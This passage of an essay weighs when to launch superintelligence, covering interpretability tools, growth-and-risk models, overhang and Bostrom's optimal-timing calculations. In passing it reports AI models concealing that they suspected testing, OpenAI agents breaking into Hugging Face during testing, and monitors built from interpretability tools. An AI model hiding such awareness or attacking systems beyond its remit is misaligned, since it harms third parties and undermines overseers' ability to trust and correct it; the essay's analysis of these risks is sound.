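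Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that people need to solve for AGI to go well, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey writes that it used to focus on a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which meant breaking a network into understandable parts and explaining how they work together. This proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving easier, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

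*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May. The autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second estimates the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate estimates, so the description has to carry information about what was going on inside the model.

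When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which a tester reading only its answers would have missed. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents with the tool did better than those without it. However, the tool's training does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods, but a monitor that runs all day cannot do that for every description.

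The older goal may still be achievable too. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary faults in the early models and in the tools for studying them, whereas many people took it as a sign that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data.

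The evidence for language models is less complete. Cammarata's preliminary checks of one model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90 percent of what he calls neuron poles have one main function. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important update but considers much of the excitement excessive. Some people had compared the 90 percent with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, though the two figures measure different things. Mowshowitz also points out that the result doesn't mean researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment. Researchers could know what each neuron does and still not know what billions of them will do together in a new situation.

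Anyone who had estimated r from interpretability in early 2025 would probably have chosen a number close to zero and missed the tools that arrived a year later. Progress this uneven makes the timing rule unreliable if people apply it only to the present moment. The arrival of those tools also gives some reason to favour a short delay. Lindsey says the team now favours work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so an extra year or two could be long enough for some of that work to improve safety before the next dangerous stage.

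But none of these results measures launch risk. A tool can double the number of hidden problems researchers find without halving the chance of a catastrophe, because it may miss the most dangerous one. Interpretability is also only one part of safety research, and I expect progress in the other parts to vary from year to year as well.

Fortunately, the first decision does not require a precise estimate. With a launch risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, some delay is worthwhile whenever r is above 0.4 percent a year. It would be surprising if a year of serious research on today's models achieved less than that. The length of the delay is much harder to choose, since the best wait is 5 years at one plausible rate and 79 years at another. (A later question is what people can guarantee when they do not know the rate at all.)

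### Is it enough to expect a solution?

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar responds to Bostrom, who wanted to delay human-level AI until researchers had solved the control problem (how to control what a superintelligence does). Agar thinks the delay is unnecessary because people will probably solve the problem anyway.

Agar divides unsolved technical problems into those that people can reasonably expect to solve and those that they cannot. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody knew how to build a battery that would last for 600, but engineers knew roughly where to look for a solution, and city planners could sensibly choose sites for charging stations assuming that one would be found. It would be silly to start building a cage for a live Tyrannosaurus, because nobody has any idea how to travel back in time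 and capture one.

Agar puts the control problem in the same group as the battery. He argues that progress in AI will solve it, so slowing that progress would only delay the solution. In terms of the timing rule, he is claiming that the launch risk falls as AI advances, not as time passes. If he is right, r is zero during a pause.

Agar's main reason is that AI will become a capable agent only gradually. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could not have planned a trip to any of the cities it named. He expects the first AIs that act on their own goals to be similarly clumsy. If a cleaning robot develops a habit of ramming people, its owners will notice and its programmers will fix it. People should therefore get many chances to correct their mistakes, much as parents do with a child, and a community of AIs should help restrain any member that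 turns hostile. Agar admits that this leaves some risk, but considers it low enough to accept for benefits such as better cancer treatment.

Some of this has held up fairly well. AI agents did misbehave before they were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and developers have been able to investigate and learn from it. But people do not always notice clumsy misbehaviour quickly. Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August 2026. The community of AIs has also been a disappointment, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face in July.

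Agar also expected programmers to rewrite any lines of code that made an AI behave badly. This isn't possible with modern models, because nobody writes the part that determines their behaviour. As *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains, developers run training data through a neural network until it works, and nobody really knows how. Developers can retrain a model in the hope of changing its behaviour.

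More basically, the control problem has to be solved before a superintelligence is launched. A solution that arrives five years after an uncontrolled superintelligence may be of no use to anyone, whereas a five-year delay in developing a better battery only means that drivers spend five more years stopping to recharge. Suppose that researchers are certain to solve the control problem within 20 years and are equally likely to solve it in any given year. If the launch happens after five years, there is a 75 percent chance that the problem is still unsolved. Each further year of delay lowers that chance by five points, as long as the research continues.

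Under the timing rule, waiting is most valuable when people expect rapid progress, so confidently expecting a solution can be a reason to wait. Agar needs the stronger claim that only more capable AI can provide the solution.

That claim is partly right. By Amodei's account, researchers in 2023 needed better models before they could learn much about alignment. But once those models exist, researchers can study them without building the next generation. The natural language autoencoder, for example, came from work on models Anthropic already had. A pause in capability development would delay the solution only once researchers had learned most of what they could from existing models, and Amodei, at least, thinks they are a long way from that.

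Agar's comparison of benefits and risks also leaves out the option of waiting. He likens AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the immediate risk of a heart attack but is worth it for the exercise. But a jogger with chest pains can see a doctor and go running next month. Delaying a superintelligence likewise postpones its benefits without giving them up, so the right comparison is between launching now and launching later, when it may be safer.

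## When does moving faster lower the total risk?

Moving faster lowers the total risk if most of the danger builds up with time and hurrying doesn't make the steps along the way much more dangerous.

### The arithmetic of speed

Suppose a stage of AI development has a catastrophe hazard of 2 percent a year and normally takes four years to cross. The probability of a catastrophe during the stage is then 7.7 percent. Developers who move twice as fast spend half as long at every level of capability within the stage, which lowers the probability to 3.9 percent.

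Now suppose the stage ends with the launch of a superintelligence, which has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe no matter when it happens. The total risk is 16.9 percent for the four-year crossing and 13.5 percent for the two-year one. Speed still helps, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the launch, so even an instant crossing would leave a total risk of 10 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the first calculation in a more general form. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level, and v(A) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. The cumulative hazard is

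X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

Doubling the speed everywhere halves X, even if the hazard rises with technology. People living through such an acceleration would see the yearly danger climb faster than before and might reasonably think that speed was making things worse, even though it was lowering the total.

If X is finite, humanity has some chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever, and any acceleration improves that chance. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain in the long run. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but a permanent one might, by making X finite. Under these assumptions, speed never makes an eventual catastrophe more likely, but it can make one come sooner, which is bad for everyone who would have lived in the meantime.

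Stopping permanently is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions they would presumably not survive. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that freezing technology would not freeze society, but that progress can still be more dangerous than stasis in a particular case. A pause adds much less risk than a permanent stop. One extra year at 2 percent adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, however long humanity lasts afterwards.

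### The time of perils

Carl Sagan and later writers argued that humanity is living through a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Moving faster is attractive if this period will end. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to think it might.

In Aschenbrenner's model, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety technology. A larger economy is more dangerous, other things being equal. But as people grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they move resources into safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. Pollution is a common example, since it gets worse as a poor country industrialises and improves once its people can afford clean air. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth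 can then be safer overall because, although each year is more dangerous at first, there are fewer dangerous years before society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety. But Aschenbrenner also found that if the danger grows steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less, it may be impossible to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner is simpler. Technology A is the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for precautions or by banning dangerous products. The hazard is

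δ = constant × A^α × x^β

In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption where it was, x falls by half and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², or 1/2. Each advance therefore lets people choose between more consumption and more safety.

Their choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The benefit of consuming another 1 percent is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is present consumption. If γ is 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take as a central estimate from economics, doubling consumption makes the next 1 percent worth about 29 percent less. The value of survival does not shrink, so people give up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1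 or less, the hazard does not fall quickly enough and catastrophe is certain.

The simulation starts from a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year and growth of 2 percent a year. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for ten years of progress. In the main example of the timing rule, waiting one year to launch a superintelligence lowered the total risk by 1.9 points. The two models describe different things, so someone could consistently want faster economic growth and slower AI development.

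### Doubts about the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people often assert that humanity is in a time of perils but seldom defend the claim. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he finds the Kuznets curve the best argument for it but is not convinced. Aschenbrenner's original model ties the danger to how much people consume, whereas the most worrying dangers probably come from new technology. If those dangers don't depend on consumption, the model gives little reason to expect them to fall.

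*existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends the link by arguing that ideas on paper do no direct damage. A civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons or advanced AI and be quite safe as long as it never built any. This is a fair point about knowledge, but AI can do harm before anyone sells or consumes it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

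Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that their newer model answers Thorstad, because its hazard rises directly with technology and falls only when people make sacrifices. But they have to assume that β is greater than α, so that sacrifices can always outpace the growing danger, and nobody knows whether this is true of AI. If α were 2 and β were 1.5, the hazard would still rise by about 41 percent when technology doubled and people spent the entire gain on safety. In that case, no amount of growth would make people safe unless they cut their consumption towards zero.

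The result also depends on sensible regulation. Growth makes people safer in the model largely because it brings forward strict regulation of dangerous technology, so the model is an odd argument against regulating AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The fixed schedule seems closer to the situation with AI, because doubling the number of chips developers buy doesn't double the speed of legislation.

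Governments may not be close to the best policy. Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much larger, because Ord's estimate leaves out the costs of regulation and most spending that also serves other purposes. Wealth also may not bring safety, even if people value their lives highly. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that fear of being conquered can drive governments to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another possible failure, in which the values of a very powerful AI become permanent before anyone recognises that consumption is raising the risk, so nobody takes the necessary precautions.

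Faster growth can even be a reason for more caution. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the dangers. In the model, adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when its productivity grows faster, because a more productive technology can do more harm and learning about it first is therefore worth more.

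### When speed itself is dangerous

So far the hazard has depended on the level of technology. It may also depend on how fast technology changes, because people have less time to test each new system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard by the speed raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then has these effects, if regulation stays the same:

| ζ | Hazard per year | Time spent | Cumulative hazard |
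|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half | Half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Half | 0.7 times |
| 1 | Double | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times | Half | Double |

When ζ is 1, developing technology is like drawing balls from Bostrom's urn, in which a few black balls mean catastrophe. Drawing faster brings out the same balls sooner. Developing no new technology would be safe if existing technologies were harmless.

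Real technology probably combines both kinds of risk. Suppose that crossing a stage at normal speed adds 0.08 to the cumulative hazard through the time it takes and 0.02 through haste, with ζ equal to 2. Doubling the speed halves the first number and doubles the second, so the total falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Doubling it again brings the total back to 0.10, while going at half the normal speed gives 0.17. The safest speed is twice the normal one. If time added 0.02 and haste added 0.08, the safest speed would be half the normal one.

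In the latest version of their growth paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may well be high. They explain, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, that transition risk can limit this rate, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is an argument against stopping permanently but not against slowing down, because the safest rate can be above zero and still much slower than the present one. 2PM, a business newsletter, therefore goes too far when it takes the paper to mean that people must outrun danger instead of waiting for it to pass.

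### Dangers that superintelligence might end

A more direct argument for hurrying towards superintelligence in particular is that it could protect people from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid war and predict the consequences of major decisions. The order of inventions could matter too, because if superintelligence came before the most dangerous kinds of biotechnology, it could help people handle them safely, whereas dangerous biotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

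But the other dangers seem small compared with the danger from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* that the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the step risk of creating AI. Natural disasters are the clearest case, because humanity and other mammals have a long record of surviving them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on that record, that natural events have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year.

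Man-made dangers have a much shorter record, so estimates of them depend more on judgement. In Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are over thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe this century. These estimates exclude wars that kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction or a permanent collapse, so they don't imply that nuclear war is unlikely. Ord's combined figures for man-made dangers other than AI imply that getting an aligned superintelligence a year earlier would avoid only about 0.08 percentage points of existential risk, even if it ended all of those dangers immediately.

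If launching carries a 20 percent risk and research reduces that risk by 10 percent a year, the timing rule justifies launching immediately only if the background hazard from the rest of the world is above 2.5 percent a year. If that hazard lasted, humanity would have only about an 8 percent chance of surviving a century.

AI itself might raise the hazard to that level for a few years, though. Bostrom warns that systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable huge swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. A pause at that stage would prolong people's exposure to these systems, when a more advanced AI might have helped to contain them. This is a better argument for speed than the risk from asteroids or existing nuclear arsenals. It is still incomplete, because people could also restrict the dangerous systems or improve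 their defences without building a superintelligence.

### The overhang argument

Another argument for speed is that slowing down now could make progress more sudden later. Chip factories and researchers would keep working during a pause in AI training, building up an unused stock of chips and ideas called an overhang. When the pause ended, developers could use it all at once.

Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year, and developers agree not to train larger models for three years. When the agreement ends, they can immediately train a model with eight times as much computing power. Without the pause, they would have reached that point in three steps and had a year to study each new model. Bostrom lists this kind of sudden jump among the ways a pause could backfire. In an extreme case, he writes, the pause might last until people could build dangerous AI on ordinary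 consumer hardware, which would make it impossible to govern.

Plentiful hardware can be harmful in other ways. *Superintelligence 27* explains that developers with a lot of computing power can succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. Small projects can also take part, and they may be less careful than large ones. But a very fast takeoff makes it more likely that a single project ends up in control, which Bostrom counted as an advantage.

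A milder version of the argument is that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Suppose a burst of effort brings next year's models out now. The burst uses up some of the easiest ideas, and it doesn't build factories or train scientists any sooner, so superintelligence arrives only six months early. Safety researchers have lost a year with weaker models and gained six months with stronger ones. If research on the stronger models is twice as productive as research on the weaker ones, the gain and the loss cancel out. The same reasoning implies that a one-year pause might delay superintelligence by only six months.

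Yudkowsky and Soares think the overhang argument is a bad one. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they point out that racing ahead can also create an overhang. If training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, the same hardware can run many fast-thinking copies as soon as training ends. AI also has plenty of room to become more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. They argue that alignment research has to happen in sequence, so racing ahead leaves less time for it.

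They add that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This may be a good reason to distrust his use of the argument, but it doesn't refute the argument itself.

The size of the overhang depends on how people design the pause. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a pause could reduce demand. If computing power then grew by 20 percent a year instead of doubling, developers would have 1.7 times as much after three years instead of eight times as much. They could also return to the frontier in several small steps when the pause ended. An agreement that limited chips as well as training would leave an even smaller overhang, though secret algorithmic research would be harder to prevent.

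The overhang argument also fits poorly with the argument about state risk. If danger depends only on the time spent at each level of technology, a sudden jump is ideal, because nobody spends time at the levels in between. If ζ is greater than 1, jumps are especially dangerous, but hurrying is dangerous too. People who use both arguments therefore have to explain why haste is safer now than it will be later. They could answer that today's AI is too weak to do the worst things, but that answer becomes less convincing as AI improves.

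There is very little evidence from real pauses. OpenAI's pause in 2026 lasted only a little over two weeks and affected one company, so it can't show what would happen after a pause of several years. The model Lifland reports suggests that developers could recover most of the time lost to a short delay in one training run, but it doesn't show that a broad pause would end in a dangerous jump.

### Where the case for speed fails

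Hurrying leaves less time for safety research. In the example at the start, the hazard is 2 percent a year and the launch risk is 10 percent after a four-year crossing, for a total risk of 16.9 percent. Finishing in two years is safer only if the launch risk is then below 13.5 percent. If research reduces the launch risk at a rate of 10 percent a year, launching two years early raises it to 12.2 percent and the total risk is 15.7 percent, so hurrying is slightly safer. If the rate is 20 percent a year, the early launch has a risk of 14.9 percent and the total is 18.3 percent, so hurrying is more dangerous. The two speeds are equally safe when the rate is about 15 percent a year.

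This example favors moving fast, because its hazard is twenty times the background hazard of 0.1 percent a year used for the timing rule. At 0.1 percent, hurrying doesn't lower the total risk if research reduces the launch risk by more than about 0.9 percent a year. Moving faster therefore helps only if the stage itself is very dangerous or research does almost nothing to reduce the launch risk.

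Hurrying would add less risk if it sped up safety research too, but another forum post, *existential risk and economic growth*, collects several reasons to expect safety research to fall behind. Wei Dai has argued that a safe AGI is harder to build than an unsafe one and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to work out how to build a safe one. Yudkowsky has argued that work on an unsafe AGI is easier to split among many people, and that an unsafe AGI benefits more from extra computing power. If so, doubling everyone's budget might cut the time needed to build a superintelligence from four years to two. The time needed to make it safe might fall only from four years to three, so developers could build a superintelligence a year before anyone knew how to control it.

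Speed is also harmful if the period after the stage is no safer. Suppose the hazard afterwards is 4 percent a year instead of close to zero. People who get through the stage in two years then face two years of that hazard, so their chance of catastrophe over the four years is 11.3 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for people who take all four years to get through.

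## What would waiting cost the people alive today?

The background hazard of 0.1 percent a year in the earlier examples covers only disasters that would end humanity, so it leaves out ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when people should launch a superintelligence if they care only about giving everyone already alive a long, good life.

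### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom finds it misleading to compare AI development to Russian roulette, as its opponents sometimes do. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of something else, most of them within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does.

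He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it works, the patient will live many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

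### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries. At that rate, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

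If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years people can expect anyway.

The general formula also allows for how good those years are. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before a successful launch and m₁ the chance afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching immediately is better than never launching if

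x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The formula gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

| Quality of life after a successful launch | If people then live 1,400 more years | If people then live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

Bostrom discussed the longer figure on The a16z Show, in an interview released on 19 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), he called 1,200 to 1,400 years "a quite conservative lower bound" because the calculation removes only the extra deaths that come with age, and a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But there is no clinical evidence that people can live that long. The 60-year column is closer to what would happen if AI cured many diseases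 without stopping ageing, and its limit is 33 percent rather than 97 percent.

### How long should people wait?

People can also launch later, when research has made it safer. In the main example of the timing rule, the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the best wait for humanity is about 30 years.

Someone with 40 years left has an average chance of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, of dying each year. The same rule then gives a stopping risk of 0.025/(0.025 + 0.1), or exactly 20 percent. The launch risk is already 20 percent, so the best wait is zero. The only change is in the goal, from maximising the chance that humanity survives to maximising the chance that each person alive today does.

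Bostrom's full model counts years of life as well as survival. If the launch happens in year t, with a risk of P at that time, the expected number of years is

E = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch, the chance that it goes well and the average lifespan afterwards. The best moment to launch is when P falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is again the rate of safety progress. In the example this is 19.4 percent, and research takes three and a half months to get there from 20 percent. (Bostrom's own tables treat 10 percent as the fall over a full year, which makes the wait eight months.)

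A longer wait is better for humanity and worse for the average person now alive:

| Wait | Chance that humanity is destroyed | Chance that a person alive today survives the launch | Expected years left for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 1,120 |
| 5 years | 12.6% | 78% | 1,090 |
| 10 years | 8.3% | 72% | 1,019 |
| 30 years | 3.9% | 47% | 676 |

At other levels of risk and rates of progress, the model gives these waits:

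| Yearly rate at which launch risk falls (r) | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 months | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10% | None | 4 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, as they do for humanity's survival. Slow research has an added problem here, because most of the people it is meant to protect die before it achieves much. Waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and research is slow but still useful. If the risk is extremely high and research makes no progress, never launching is best in the model.

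These waits depend on large gains in lifespan, but hardly on whether people would live for 1,400 years or a million. The wait in the main example falls from three and a half months to zero if people would live for a million years, and rises to 11 years if they would live for 60, because they would then gain much less by hurrying.

### A problem with the death rate

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The model's constant rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom gets the average lifespan right, but he spreads deaths evenly over people's lives when most come in old age.

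This matters a lot for the main example. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the timing rule gives a stopping risk of 7 percent and a wait of about ten years. (The true answer is slightly shorter, because the people now alive will have a higher death rate as they get older.)

Counting expected deaths gives about the same answer. One year of research lowers the launch risk from 20 percent to 18.1 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that prevents about 156 million deaths on average, while 62 million people die during that year of waiting. By the tenth year the easiest safety gains have been made, and another year of research prevents only about 63 million deaths.

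The choice of whose survival to count therefore shortens the best wait from 30 years to about ten. The constant death rate accounts for most of the remaining drop to almost no wait.

### Patience, quality of life and caution

Many people care less about what happens to them in a thousand years than about what happens next year. Bostrom models this by discounting each future year by a fixed percentage. Discounting makes the very long life after a successful launch less valuable but barely changes the value of the next few years, so it normally favours waiting. At a rate of 3 percent, the best wait in the main example rises from three and a half months to about two and a half years.

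If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement. This table uses Bostrom's formulas to find the highest risk at which people should launch immediately, if research still reduces the risk by 10 percent a year:

| Quality of life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
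|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Ten times as good | 19.9% | 33.5% |

Even an infinitely good future would raise the last figure only to 35.5 percent. Once the future is good enough, people's present lives hardly affect the calculation, and the main aim becomes surviving to reach that future. Similarly, a patient offered a perfect life after surgery would still wait a month if waiting halved the chance of dying during the operation.

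So far, living 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as good as living 40. Most people probably don't value extra years this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom therefore tries a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics studies. A person with these preferences would take the coin toss only if winning multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6.

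This caution has a fairly small effect. With 3 percent discounting and a future twice as good as the present, the best choice in the main example changes from launching immediately to waiting about a year. When the only options are to launch now or never, and there is no discounting, the acceptable risk falls only from 97 percent to 93 percent.

### People with less time to wait

An average also hides large differences between people. Under Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch in the main example at any risk below about 50 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly four years for it to fall. People who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people.

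Many moral views give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this shortens the best wait further. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is lower.

An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a young person but has already had a long life, so it isn't obvious which of them is worse off. Bostrom imagines a single dose of a treatment and two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without it but would live to 50 with it. He thinks it would be strange to favour the 10-year-old just for having lived less, so he prefers to count either the years a person has left or the total length of their life. In rich countries, both methods tend to support hurrying.

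On another view, people need about 70 good years, and living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, the young would have a lot to lose, and it would be best to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people may be judging old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but little evidence about whether they want to live another thousand years.

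### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Advanced AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examines how much existential risk these gains could justify. In the main example, a planner must decide how long to use AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

Each extra year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent from then on and carries a 1 percent risk of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes the multiple is about six today. It rises as people get richer.

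The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (γ). If γ is 1, the multiple rises slowly, so the planner uses the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times as rich and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. For Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate of 1.5, the same calculation gives about eight years of use and a total risk of about 8 percent.

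According to Bostrom's summary of earlier work, Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. People who can already buy almost anything may still want to live longer. Bostrom's high limits therefore come mainly from his assumption about lifespan, and a superintelligence that made everyone rich without greatly extending their lives would justify far less risk.

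### Would a 97 percent risk really be acceptable?

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the risk in his formulas can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone then counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. But almost everyone would consider it monstrous for a government to kill eight billion people to give the other 250 million people 1,400 years of life, even though this would slightly raise the average lifespan.

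A defender could answer that if nobody knows who will survive, both plans give each person the same 3 percent chance of a very long life, so someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either. This is true, but most people care about more than their own survival. They may object to the certain killing of billions, or they may think the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom's formula doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

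The 97 percent limit also applies only if people must choose between launching now and never launching. If they can wait while research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to wait about 16 years, until the risk is below 20 percent. Treating the 97 percent result as his advice about when to launch would be unfair.

Consent is a more serious problem for the surgery analogy. A surgeon may not operate on a heart patient who refuses, even if the operation would add years to their life. A company that launches a superintelligence makes the decision for everyone, whether or not they consent. Some people would rather have 40 safe years than gamble on 1,400, and others don't want to live for centuries.

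The best reply is that waiting also imposes deaths on people who haven't agreed to them. A dying patient who would take the gamble can't if everyone else decides to wait. Eight billion people would never all agree on a launch date, so requiring unanimous consent would favour whatever happens by default. But this doesn't make the two choices equal. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and launching at a 20 percent risk is much closer to killing. At the very least, the lack of unanimous agreement is a reason to let governments and the public decide instead of a single company.

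The benefits might also go to only a few people. Suppose a successful launch gave 1,400 years of life to one person in ten and left everyone else with 40. The average would be 176 years, and the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would still be 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain in lifespan. The model also assumes that death is the worst possible result. If there were a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years that were as bad as the good ones are good, the acceptable risk of death would fall from 97 percent to 87 percent.

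Finally, people might find a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that people would then lose much less by waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, since most people alive today could still expect to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, which makes the comparison with 40 remaining years look more certain than it is. Someone who expects such a breakthrough in the next few decades should want a longer wait than his main tables give.

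### What about future generations?

Bostrom calculates from a person-affecting view, so he doesn't count the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Supporters of this view argue that nobody is harmed by never being born, and that helping people who exist matters more than creating new ones.

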